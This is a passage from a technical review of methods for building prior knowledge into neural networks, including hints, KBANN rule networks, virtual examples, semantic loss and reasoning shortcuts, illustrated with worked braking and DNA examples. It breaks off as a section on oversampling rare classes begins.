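The invariance error is the squared change in output when the input is transformed, and it becomes a slope penalty when the transformation is small. The binary error is useful when the right answer is always 0 or 1 but the model can output any number in between. An output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, an output of 0.9 has an error of 0.09, and an output of exactly 0 or 1 has an error of zero, even if it is the wrong answer.

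Other choices are possible, and $E_m$ depends on them. The only firm requirement is that $E_m$ be zero for a model that matches $f$ perfectly, since otherwise training would push the model away from the right answer. The training program treats ordinary labelled examples as another hint, $H_0$, whose error on example $n$ is $(g(x_n)-f(x_n))^2$.

### Examples without labels

Of these errors, only the one for $H_0$ contains the correct answer $f(x)$. An approximation hint needs a range, and the other three types need no value at all. For example, to test a model for monotonicity, the program feeds in two loan applications that differ only in income and compares the outputs, so nobody has to know whether either applicant would repay the loan.

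The two people therefore don't have to exist. A bank can learn the correct answer for a real customer only by lending money and waiting, but a program can make up any number of applicants and check the model's consistency on them. In *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1994) calls such cases virtual examples and considers the ability to invent them crucial, because hints were used to make up for a shortage of labelled examples. For some hints, such as oddness, the engineer can also use data augmentation, as Pomerleau did, and train with unchanged software, but that still requires a recorded answer to start from.

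The made-up inputs still have to cover the region where the property matters. *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) observes that random numbers do this well enough for a table with a few columns but not for photographs.

### A satisfied hint and a wrong answer

An invented example shows how much a hint can help with a danger missing from the records. A model sets a car's braking, from 0 for none to 1 for full, based on how fast the car is closing in on an obstacle a fixed distance ahead. The recorded drives contain no closing speed above 20 m/s. The engineers know that braking must not fall as closing speed rises, so they generate pairs of speeds above 20 m/s and train the model on the monotonicity error.

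Suppose the model's braking output is 0.8 at 30 m/s and 0.7 at 35 m/s. The model brakes less at the higher speed, which it should not do, and the error for this pair is $(0.8-0.7)^2 = 0.01$. Training will reduce this error, but it can do so just as well by weakening the braking at 30 m/s as by strengthening it at 35 m/s.

Suppose the model has correctly learned to brake at 0.4 when the closing speed is 20 m/s, but its output stays at 0.4 for every higher speed. The output never falls as speed rises, so the error is zero on every pair. If a closing speed of 35 m/s calls for full braking, the car will hit the obstacle even though the model satisfies the hint.

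The hint still makes the correct answer at 20 m/s a lower limit for higher speeds that nobody recorded. A model that satisfies it must brake at 0.4 or more at 35 m/s, whereas without it the output could be anything, including 0.1. To constrain the output further, the engineers could add an approximation hint that braking at 35 m/s must lie between 0.9 and 1. An output of 0.4 would then have an error of $(0.4-0.9)^2 = 0.25$, but the engineers would need to know roughly what the right answer is. An invariance hint can carry over the whole answer from a recorded case to an unrecorded one. If the colour of a lorry should make no difference to braking, the right response to a recorded red lorry is also right for a yellow one that was not recorded.

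Abu-Mostafa judges any set of hints by how reliably near-zero errors on all the hints predict that the model's actual error is also near zero. By this criterion, the monotonicity hint and the recorded drives are a poor set for high-speed braking, and better training would not improve the set.

### Balancing several hints

A model with several hints has several errors to reduce, and progress on one may undo progress on another. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum,

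$$\sum_{m=0}^{M} \alpha_m E_m,$$

in which the weight $\alpha_m$ expresses how important hint $H_m$ is. Abu-Mostafa turns the weights into numbers of examples. If monotonicity is to count three times as much as the labelled data, the program can draw 300 pairs for every 100 labelled examples and leave the error formulas alone. The balance then becomes a matter of scheduling, meaning which hint the program works on next.

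A fixed schedule sets the order of the hints in advance. Simple rotation takes one batch of each hint in turn, and weighted rotation returns more often to hints that are important or hard to learn. An adaptive schedule picks the next hint based on how training is going. The maximum error schedule picks the hint on which the model currently has the largest error. A weighted version first multiplies each error by a factor, because errors on different hints may have different numerical ranges.

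Comparing the errors one by one ignores that hints can overlap, so that training on one also improves another. Abu-Mostafa's Adaptive Minimization is meant to deal with this. It requires a formula that estimates the model's actual error from its errors on the hints. The program calculates the estimate $M+1$ times, leaving out a different hint each time, and then trains on the hint whose omission gives the lowest estimate. If the formula is a plain sum and the three current errors are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, leaving out each in turn gives 0.05, 0.11 and 0.14, so the program trains on the hint with the error of 0.10. A plain sum always selects the hint with the largest error, so the method differs from the maximum error schedule only when the formula is not a sum. Cataltepe (1994), in *The Scheduling Problem in Learning From Hints*, a thesis from Abu-Mostafa's group, shows that the maximum error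 schedule is a special case of Adaptive Minimization.

Cataltepe tested several schedules on an artificial yes-or-no function with two known invariances. The answer stayed the same if all the inputs changed sign, or if each input moved along one place and the last moved to the front. Cataltepe trained small networks on 10, 20, 50 or 80 labelled examples. Hints generally lowered the error on new cases, except with only 10 examples, where they mostly did not help. Cataltepe had expected the maximum error schedule to do best, but all the schedules that used hints performed about equally well. Choosing bad weights affected the results more than choosing among reasonable schedules. In a run that gave the two invariances too much weight, the error swung up and down and never settled at a low value.

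### Estimating the error from unlabelled pairs

Adaptive Minimization is only as good as its formula for the actual error, and Cataltepe derived one for a yes-or-no target with known invariances. Let $n(x) = |f(x)-g(x)|$ be the size of the model's mistake on input $x$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then $E = \mu^2+\sigma^2$. For an invariant pair, $f(x)$ equals $f(x')$, so the difference between the two outputs has the same size as the difference between the two mistakes. If these mistakes are independent of each other, then

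$$\text{average of } (g(x)-g(x'))^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

Pairs without labels therefore give an estimate of $\sigma^2$, and the labelled examples supply $\mu$.

In one run, Cataltepe trained a network on only 50 labelled examples. Its error on them kept falling after its error on new cases had begun to rise, the usual sign of memorising. The estimate also rose, so the unlabelled pairs revealed a problem that the training error did not show.

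The estimate failed in a run with only 10 labelled examples and training on both invariances. The errors on the examples and on both hints fell, and so did the estimate, while the actual error rose, as in the braking problem. More careful training would not fix this weakness in the formula. A network that has learned the invariance makes the same mistake on both members of a pair, so the two mistakes are no longer independent and their difference does not indicate their size.

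### Trading currencies with a symmetry hint

Abu-Mostafa tested the method in currency trading, where relevant training data is limited and very noisy. He explains the difficulty by comparing a trading program with one that reads printed characters. A good reading program is right nearly all the time, so few bad ones will look good by luck, but a good trading program is right only slightly more than half the time. Someone who predicts the market by tossing a coin every day for 500 days has about a 20% chance of being right on 260 or more of them, so anyone who searches thousands of useless trading rules will find many that look profitable. Adding older data doesn't solve this, because markets change and old price patterns may no longer hold.

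The hint was that the market is symmetric between the two currencies. When the dollar rises from 1.60 to 1.65 German marks, the mark falls from 62.5 to 60.6 US cents. If a certain pattern in the dollar's price tends to precede a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the mark's price should precede a rise in the mark.

Abu-Mostafa trained networks to trade the dollar against the British pound, the German mark, the Japanese yen and the Swiss franc. Each network received only the closing prices from the previous 21 days. It trained on 500 days and traded on the next 253, within a period that ended in November 1990. Over more than 150 runs per currency, the average yearly return after trading costs was roughly 5% without the hint and 10% with it, and the return improved in all four markets.

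Any restriction can help a network that is fitting noise, so the gain might have had nothing to do with symmetry. Abu-Mostafa ran two controls. In one, the program used the same extra inputs with random target outputs, and returns were close to those without any hint. In the other, it used the same examples but taught the opposite of the symmetry, and returns were worse than with no hint. The second control is stronger evidence that the hint's content mattered. A false hint should restrict the network about as much as the true one, whereas random targets form no consistent rule and so hardly restrict it in the way a symmetry does.

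The size of the gain is less certain. Abu-Mostafa's error bars assume that the runs are independent, but all the runs used the same few years of prices, and all four markets involve the dollar. The several hundred runs show that the result does not depend on a network's random starting weights, but they don't show that it would recur in another decade.

Abu-Mostafa also writes that the ultimate test of the symmetry's validity is its effect on performance. A trader can apply that test because new prices arrive every day. But if a hazard is missing from the records, there are no cases to test a hint on, so a false hint could go unnoticed until the first accident.

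### Loans and blood tests

In *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), Sill and Abu-Mostafa reported the first practical applications of the monotonicity hint. One task was to predict whether a credit card applicant would default, based on six numerical facts about the applicant, with data on 666 people. The other was to predict how many alcoholic drinks a patient had per day, based on five blood tests, with records of 345 patients.

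Sill and Abu-Mostafa derived their training objective from probability theory. Before seeing any data, they treat a function as less likely the more it violates monotonicity, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda E_h}$, where $E_h$ is its average monotonicity error and $\lambda$ expresses how firmly they believe in the property. Looking for the most probable function given the data then amounts to maximising

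$$\log P(\text{data} \mid g) - \lambda E_h,$$

which is the ordinary objective with a penalty for violating the hint. They set $\lambda$ to 5,000, a deliberately high value that they did not tune. At that setting, a function with an average monotonicity error of 0.001 starts out about 150 times less likely than a perfectly monotonic one.

For each input variable, the program generated 500 pairs of made-up people who differed only in that variable. Sill and Abu-Mostafa compared the resulting model with a linear model, a network trained until its training error stopped falling, and a network whose training stopped when its error on a separate set of cases was lowest. They averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data into training and test cases.

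| Method | Credit: wrong predictions | Drinks: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Network, fully trained | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Network, stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
| Network with monotonicity hints | 21.8% | 0.830 |

On the second task, always predicting the average number of drinks would give an error of 1. Without hints, the networks were no better than a linear model, because overfitting cancelled the gain from their flexibility. The hints removed the harmful part of that flexibility. In the credit task, they reduced the monotonicity error on new pairs from about 0.005 in the fully trained network to 0.00002.

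The improvement is real but small. Each split of the credit data had 116 test applicants, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the network whose training was stopped early means about two fewer mistakes per split. The experiment also used little expert knowledge. The bank had kept the meaning of the six facts secret, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa assumed that they were things like salary and debt. They fitted a linear model to the training data and used the signs of its weights to decide whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. Their own contribution was the assumption that this direction stays the same across a fact's whole range.

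The two tasks also provide little evidence about kinds of case missing from the training data, because the training and test people came from the same records. The made-up pairs came from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training data, so most of them resembled recorded people too. A test closer to the braking problem would have trained on applicants with low salaries and tested on those with high ones. Sill and Abu-Mostafa recommend monotonicity hints where examples are few and noisy and the target is at least roughly monotonic. They accept that a slightly false hint can make some correct answers harder to reach and still improve results overall. Using such a hint is risky for rare dangers, because the dangerous case may be the exception to the rule.

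### How much a hint is worth

Abu-Mostafa's review *Hints* (1995) distinguishes two ways a hint can help. A hint has information value if it rules out functions that the examples leave open, and complexity value if it makes the right function easier to find. He had earlier drawn the same contrast for learning in general in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, which separates whether the examples contain enough information to determine the function from whether there is a fast way to construct it from them. When the examples already single out one function, a hint has no information value but may still shorten the search. For a danger missing from the records, a hint needs information value, since a faster search cannot supply a fact that the data lacks.

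The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension provides a way to measure a hint's information value. It is the largest number of inputs for which a model, with suitable parameters, can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, a very simple model might decide whether to brake by comparing the closing speed with a threshold, and it may learn either "brake above the threshold" or "brake below it". It can produce all four patterns for two different speeds, but it cannot produce yes, no, yes for three speeds in increasing order, so its VC dimension is 2. The hint that braking must not stop as speed rises leaves only "brake above the threshold". The model can then no longer produce yes, no for two increasing speeds, so its VC dimension drops to 1.

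With a lower VC dimension, fewer labelled examples are needed before a low training error can be trusted on new cases. In *Hints and the VC Dimension* (1993), Abu-Mostafa analyses this reduction and also defines a VC dimension for the hint itself, which he uses to estimate how many examples a model needs to "absorb" the hint. A hint can have a VC dimension because a model either satisfies or violates it on a given pair, which is again a yes-or-no answer. In *Invariance hints and the VC dimension*, another thesis from the Caltech group, Fyfe (1992) examines how far unlabelled pairs can replace labelled examples. This depends on the VC dimensions involved, and simple simulations confirmed that the pairs help.

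These guarantees hold only for new cases from the distribution that supplied the examples. With a hint, the engineer chooses that distribution. If the pairs include closing speeds of up to 40 m/s, enough pairs will ensure that braking almost never falls with speed anywhere in that range. But the guarantee covers only the hint, not whether 0.4 is the right amount of braking at 35 m/s. That depends on labelled examples, which stop at 20 m/s.

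With more than one input, a monotonicity hint can still allow every pattern of answers on a set of cases. Suppose that braking must not decrease when the closing speed rises or when the obstacle is nearer, and take a series of cases in which each obstacle is approaching faster than the last but is also further away. The hint does not determine which of two such cases needs more braking, so it allows every pattern of answers, however long the series. Sill (1998), in *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems*, shows that the class of all monotonic functions has infinite VC dimension. For many realistic distributions, however, such series are uncommon enough that the expected number of possible patterns stays modest, and Sill could still derive limits on the error. The thesis also describes a model that is monotonic by construction, without a penalty or pairs, but Sill recommends the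 penalty when monotonicity may not hold strictly.

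## Rules built into the network instead of the data, 1990 to 2025

The penalty that Sill recommended is one way to use rules that may not hold strictly. Computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin used another, building the rules into a neural network before training and then letting the training examples correct them. They used the term "domain theory" for a set of rules about a task that is roughly right but might be incomplete or partly wrong. *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) reports an early application, and *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes the full system, called KBANN.

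Towell and Shavlik hoped that rules would help with uncommon cases missing from the training examples. A rule can refer to an arbitrarily small set of possible inputs, so an expert can write one for a situation that nobody has recorded.

### From rules to a network

Each rule in KBANN has the form "this conclusion holds if these conditions hold", and the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another. A program turns the rules into a network in seven steps.

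The program first rewrites rules that share a conclusion. Suppose one rule derives A from B, C and D, and another derives A from D, E, F and G. The program creates an intermediate conclusion for each set of conditions, and A follows from either intermediate conclusion. Without this step, all six conditions would feed into a single unit. If B, C and D were enough to activate that unit, B, E and F would be too, although no rule has those three as its conditions.

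Next, the program makes one unit for every condition and conclusion. Known facts become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become units in between. A link runs from each condition to its conclusion. Its weight is $\omega$ if the condition must be true and $-\omega$ if it must be false, and Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that $\omega = 4$ works well. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and passes on the activation

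$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{sum}-\text{bias})}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. For a rule with $P$ conditions that must be true, the program sets the bias to $(P-\tfrac12)\,\omega$.

For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", the links from B, C and D have weight 4, the link from E has weight −4, and the bias is $2.5 \times 4 = 10$.

| Situation | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
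| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and C true, D and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All four true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All four false | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |

The sum exceeds the bias only for the combination of conditions in the rule. When any one of several conditions is enough for a conclusion, the program sets the bias to $\omega/2 = 2$, so that a single true condition brings the sum above it.

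At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules and makes the same mistakes. The other five steps prepare it for training. The program numbers the units by their distance from the inputs and, if the user asks, adds extra units between the inputs and outputs. It also adds input units for facts that the rules leave out but an expert considers relevant. It then adds a link with a weight of zero between any units on neighbouring levels that are not yet linked. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight and bias, because units with identical weights would otherwise learn the same thing.

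Training then adjusts all the weights with backpropagation, the standard procedure for neural networks. Towell and Shavlik had to replace the usual squared-error loss with cross-entropy, because a network built from rules starts out with outputs near 0 or 1 even where the rules are wrong. With squared error, each correction contains the factor $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the output. If the output is 0.99 and should be 0, this factor is about 0.01, so the network barely learns from the mistake. Corrections under cross-entropy do not contain this factor.

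This design can preserve an expert's rule about a hazard that is missing from the training records. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit at the start of the link. If an input unit stands for "ball in the street" and no training example contains a ball, that unit is always at 0 and the weight on its link never changes. The trained network can therefore still react to a ball, even though nobody constructed an example with one. Training could still weaken that reaction by changing the biases and the weights between the ball's link and the output. Towell and Shavlik did not test this case. Their test examples came from the same collections as their training examples.

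### Tests on DNA

Those collections came from molecular biology, where DNA can be treated as a string of the letters A, G, T and C. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches that precede a gene. The examples were 53 promoters and 53 other strings, each 57 letters long. Noordewier had drawn up the rules from the biological literature. Under them, a promoter had to match several patterns, each at a certain position, such as TTGACA starting 36 letters before the gene.

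On their own, the rules recognised none of the 53 promoters, but the KBANN network built from them learned far faster than a plain network. Its error on new examples was about 20 percentage points lower with small training sets, and still about 4 points lower with 80 training examples. KBANN needed roughly 15 examples to come within 5 points of its final error, and the plain network needed more than 50.

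The form of the rules probably explains how they could fail completely and still help. A pattern of six letters becomes a unit with six weights of 4 and a bias of 22. A string that matches five of the letters gives a weighted sum of 20 and an activation of only 0.12. If training lowers the bias to 18, the same string gives an activation of 0.88. The biologists' patterns were in the right places but too strict, and relaxing a pattern takes much less data than discovering one. Towell and Shavlik also conclude that KBANN works best with rules that are too specific.

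The other task was to find splice junctions, the borders between stretches of DNA that a cell keeps and stretches that it cuts out when it makes a protein. The data held 3,190 strings of 60 letters, and about half of the strings contained no junction. The rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, mostly by labeling them "no junction". They found 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other. KBANN's error rate was again about 20 percentage points lower than the plain network's on small training sets, but about 2 points higher on the largest set, which had about 2,400 examples.

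Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for this reversal. The splice-junction rules were sparse and gave the network few useful intermediate conclusions. The rules may also have kept the network close to the experts' solution when the data supported a better one. Shavlik (1994), in a review of the field titled *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, reports a related weakness in networks built from rules, which discard irrelevant rules well but cope less well with missing ones. The network has no unit for a missing rule, so somebody has to add units during training.

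Further tests on the promoter data showed that KBANN's advantage came from the combination of structure and initial weights that the rules gave it. Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same units and links as KBANN but with random weights, and these did no better than plain networks. They also took plain networks and connected them at first only to the letters that the rules mention. After they added back a small share of the missing links, these networks beat fully connected ones but never matched KBANN.

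### Deliberately damaged rules

Experts make mistakes, so Towell and Shavlik also deliberately damaged the promoter rules, step by step, and trained a network from each version. KBANN still did better than a plain network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones. It also tolerated the loss of up to 10% of the rules. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the absence of a letter that should be present, did the most harm. When they reversed 30% of the conditions, the network did worse than one without any rules. They advise experts to include a rule if it might be useful, but to leave out anything that is false.

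That advice is less safe for rare dangers. Adding random rules had almost no effect on accuracy, but Towell and Shavlik explain that such a rule had four conditions on average, and a random letter meets each condition one time in four. The rule would match only one string in 256, so it probably matched no example in the training or test data. A false rule about a rare hazard would look just as harmless, as would a false hint.

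### The same rules as artificial examples

KBANN works only with networks that its own program has built. In *A Generalized Method for Integrating Rule-based Knowledge into Inductive Methods*, Al Iqbal (2011) turned the same kind of rules for the same two DNA tasks into virtual examples, which any learning method can use. Language model developers have since done something similar with written principles.

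Al Iqbal's program, RASCAL, first rewrites the rules until each one leads directly from input facts to the final answer. This increases the number of rules from 16 to 64 for promoters and from 65 to 260 for splice junctions. To make an example from a rule, the program fills in the facts that the rule requires, chooses all other facts at random and attaches the rule's conclusion as the label. For the rule "positive if a and x are true and y is false", in a task with five facts, it sets a and x to true and y to false, then picks b and z at random. This works for strings of letters but not for an image of a ball in a street, because random pixels around the ball would not look like a street.

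Since rules can be wrong, RASCAL gives each one a score, which determines how many examples it contributes. The score is the average of three numbers:

$$U = \tfrac13\left(\frac{S}{M+1} + \frac{M}{N} + \frac{K-L}{K}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded examples, $M$ the number that meet the rule's conditions, and $S$ the number of those that the rule classifies correctly. $K$ is the number of facts in an example and $L$ the number that the rule mentions, so the last fraction favours general rules.

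This scoring is poorly suited to rare hazards. Suppose a rule with three conditions out of five facts matches 40 of 100 recorded examples and is correct for 35 of them. Its score is $\tfrac13(0.85+0.4+0.4) = 0.55$. A rule of the same length about a situation that nobody recorded has $M = S = 0$ and scores $\tfrac13 \times 0.4 = 0.13$. RASCAL would make about four times as many examples from the rule that the data already illustrates as from the rule about the unrecorded situation.

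RASCAL also deletes recorded examples that contradict well-supported rules. For this step it scores rules without the generality term, so the first rule scores 0.63. The program removes all five exceptions from the training data if no other rule supports them and the user sets the threshold just above 0.51, the lowest value that Al Iqbal recommends. This cleaning can help when the data contains errors, but an exception to a good rule may also be the only recorded example of a danger.

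The method worked well on the DNA tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers on new examples. The networks in every row except the last trained on 30% of the recorded data.

| Method and training data | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, recorded examples | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Plain network, recorded and virtual examples | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| KBANN, recorded examples | 92.2% | 89.3% |
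| Plain network, virtual examples only | 78.2% | 76.1% |

Virtual examples brought a plain network to about the level of KBANN, so on these tasks it made little difference whether the knowledge entered through the weights or the data. The last row shows how much the rules conveyed by themselves. On splice junctions, 76% is well above the 50% from always answering "no junction". On promoters, 78% is hardly better than always answering "no", because three quarters of the strings in this larger collection were negative.

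### What safety engineers asked for

Building rules into a network, unlike adding virtual examples, also promised to let engineers read the rules. In the early 2000s, industry used neural networks in medicine, process control and defence, but usually only to advise. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), by Kurd and Kelly of the University of York, attributes this to the lack of a convincing argument that a network was safe enough to act by itself. Kurd and Kelly considered good test results insufficient and wanted an analysis of what the network does internally, comparable to what safety standards require for ordinary software.

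They set out four criteria:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards the engineers have identified and dealt with.
- Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns, so that new training does not spoil responses that were correct before.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

An ordinary network makes such an analysis hard because its function is spread over all its weights. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) therefore recommend networks that represent knowledge in a form people can understand, with KBANN as one model. In their procedure, experts write the initial rules and engineers examine how each rule could lead to a hazard. The network then trains and may add new rules. Engineers extract the rules from the trained network,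 check them again and put the corrected set back. After that, the network may keep learning, even while the system is in use, but only within fixed limits.

Kurd and Kelly based a more detailed design on fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies such a network to aircraft engines. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) derives the limits on the network's learning from a hazard analysis.

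Limiting how much a network may change also limits how much it can learn, and Kurd and Kelly call the balance between performance and safety one of the main challenges. The limits cover only the hazards that engineers have identified, and Kurd and Kelly acknowledge that it is hard to show that engineers have identified them all.

Reading the rules is informative only if their terms mean what they appear to mean. In the DNA tasks they did, because an input unit for "T at position −36" responds only to that letter at that position. In a camera image, no single pixel represents a pedestrian, so the network has to learn to recognise pedestrians before it can apply a rule about them.

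### Rules as a penalty in deep networks

Networks with many layers became the standard tool for images in the 2010s, and many researchers then moved rules from the structure into the loss. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, the rule is a logical statement $\alpha$ about the network's outputs. The network produces a probability $p_i$ for each output. If a program decided every output at random, with these probabilities, the result would sometimes satisfy the rule and sometimes violate it. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it satisfies the rule:

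$$L(\alpha,p) = -\log \sum_{x \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i).$$

Suppose a driving network has two outputs, "go" and "stop", and the rule is that exactly one must be true. If both have probability 0.5, the chance of satisfying the rule is $0.25+0.25 = 0.5$ and the semantic loss is 0.69. With 0.9 for "go" and 0.1 for "stop", the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, because the rule doesn't determine which answer is right. Like a hint penalty, the semantic loss needs no label and is added to the ordinary loss with a chosen weight.

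Xu and colleagues tested the "exactly one" rule on pictures of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 of the training pictures. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. An older method that only rewards confident answers reached 96.3%, so the rule accounts for only part of the gain. When all the pictures had labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it). A network that fits all its labels already satisfies the rule on the training data, so the semantic loss is close to zero there.

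Results were clearer with harder rules. In one task, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections removed, and the rule required the marked connections to form a path between those points.

| Share of test answers | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Form a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Are exactly the right path | 5.6% | 28.5% |

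The penalty made right answers five times as common. It also raised the share of valid but wrong answers from about 1% to 41%. A check for rule violations alone would pass all of these wrong answers.

The loss can take a lot of computation because it sums over every combination of outputs that satisfies the rule, and the number of these combinations can double with each additional output. Xu and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit that computes the sum efficiently, but for some rules the conversion is also very hard.

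Training with the semantic loss also does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule afterwards. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of systems that combine networks with logical rules, point out that the rule is not used once training has ended. The network may violate it on new inputs, even if its training loss reached exactly zero. Other systems keep the rules in a final layer, which computes the decision from what the network has recognised and cannot output a decision that violates them.

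### Obeying a rule with the wrong concepts

A system of the second kind might decide whether a car may proceed. A network detects two concepts in the camera picture, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the final layer applies the rule that the car must stop if either is present. The training pictures are labeled only with the correct decision, stop or go, because labeling the concepts is expensive.

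If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops for pedestrians. The decision is correct on every training picture and the rule holds, so the loss is as low as it can be and training does not correct the confusion. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such errors, called reasoning shortcuts, in which the system fits the training decisions as well as possible but its concepts do not match the real ones.

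The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add an exception that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will then let the ambulance drive at them, even though the final layer applies the rule correctly. The earlier tests did not reveal this confusion.

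Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Write $g$ for the true concepts in a scene, $\beta(g)$ for the decision that follows from them, and $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts that the network reports. The number of ways to report concepts that fit all the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\},$$

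where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

With two concepts there are four types of scene: neither present, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The network must report an empty scene as empty, or the car would stop unnecessarily. For each of the other three, it can report any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways to label the scenes and still get every decision right. One of these labels every scene correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures of the same four types do not reduce the number. If the training data contains no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, the network may report any of the four combinations for such a scene, and the count rises to $3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$.

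Experiments confirm that networks can learn shortcuts even from complete data. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using every pair of digits but labeling each pair only with its sum. They tested three ways of combining networks with rules and kept 30 almost perfectly trained networks for each. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut.

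A rule can also fail more simply, when a network satisfies it without learning the concept behind it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, a 2026 paper that proposes its own remedy, describes this problem. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" holds in every scene if the network never reports a pedestrian. Labels can prevent this, so the paper considers the problem most serious where rules supply most of the supervision. Rules may be the only supervision available for a hazard without recorded examples.

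Shortcuts also undermine the inspection that Kurd and Kelly wanted. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues mention software that can prove statements such as "this vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". If "pedestrian" here means whatever the network recognizes as one, the vehicle may still hit people even when the proof is valid. The system's explanations are also misleading, since it would report a red light as its reason for stopping in front of a person.

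### Remedies and their costs

The direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the decisions. If every concept has a correct label in every type of scene, only the correct reading fits the data. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, using a system whose final layer guarantees that the rules hold. The F1 scores below combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 100 as the best.

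| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using few of the concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. An engineer who compared the networks by action score alone would therefore choose the one with worse concepts, which is the wrong one for reuse. The low concept score is partly due to the difficulty of the scenes, since even networks with full concept labels reached only about 60. The labels also have to be correct. They did not help with left turns, because the relevant concepts were marked absent in many pictures where they were present.

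Training on several tasks that use the same concepts under different rules may solve the problem with less effort. In the driving example, the training data could also include emergencies, in which the right decision is to stop only for pedestrians. A scene with only a red light would then be the only kind that requires stopping normally and going in an emergency, so the network would have to identify it correctly to get both decisions right. Of the 27 readings, 4 would remain. All 4 include pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether a red light is reported when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither decision. Marconato and colleagues saw a similarly strong effect with digits. Networks that learned both to add and to multiply scored 98 or more on the concepts, while networks that only learned to add scored about zero. But somebody has to find or design the additional task and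 collect examples for it, and emergencies with pedestrians on the road are rare.

Another approach restricts the network so that each concept depends only on its own part of the input. This is easy for adding digits, because the same small network can read each digit separately, and the restriction removed the shortcuts in all the runs with complete data. A street scene has no such simple division, because pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same picture. Even with digits, the restriction still failed when training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. Networks trained this way with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

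On this incomplete data, Marconato and colleagues combined the restriction with three other remedies. They labelled some of the concepts, added the penalty for using few concepts, and required the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which is difficult for complex pictures. None of the three was reliable by itself, but together they brought the concept score above 96 for two of the systems, though only to 47 for the semantic loss. Experts can also write stricter rules, if such rules exist and still allow the correct concepts.

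The 2025 overview concludes that preventing shortcuts without a large labelling effort is still an open problem. For hazards with no recorded pictures, people would have to make the pictures before they could label them.

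## Making more examples of a rare class, 2002 to 2026

If a danger appears in the records at least a few times, engineers can make more examples from those cases. The simplest way is to repeat them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recorded scenes contain a certain hazard. If the training data includes each of these scenes 999 times, they make up half of the data. Multiplying the loss on each hazardous scene by 999 has the same effect on training, because 999 copies of a scene add its loss 999 times. The only expert knowledge either method needs is a judgement of how much the rare cases should count.

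Oversampling makes a rare class more common in the training data by adding examples of it, such as repeats of existing ones. Undersampling instead discards examples of the common class.

### Interpolating between rare cases

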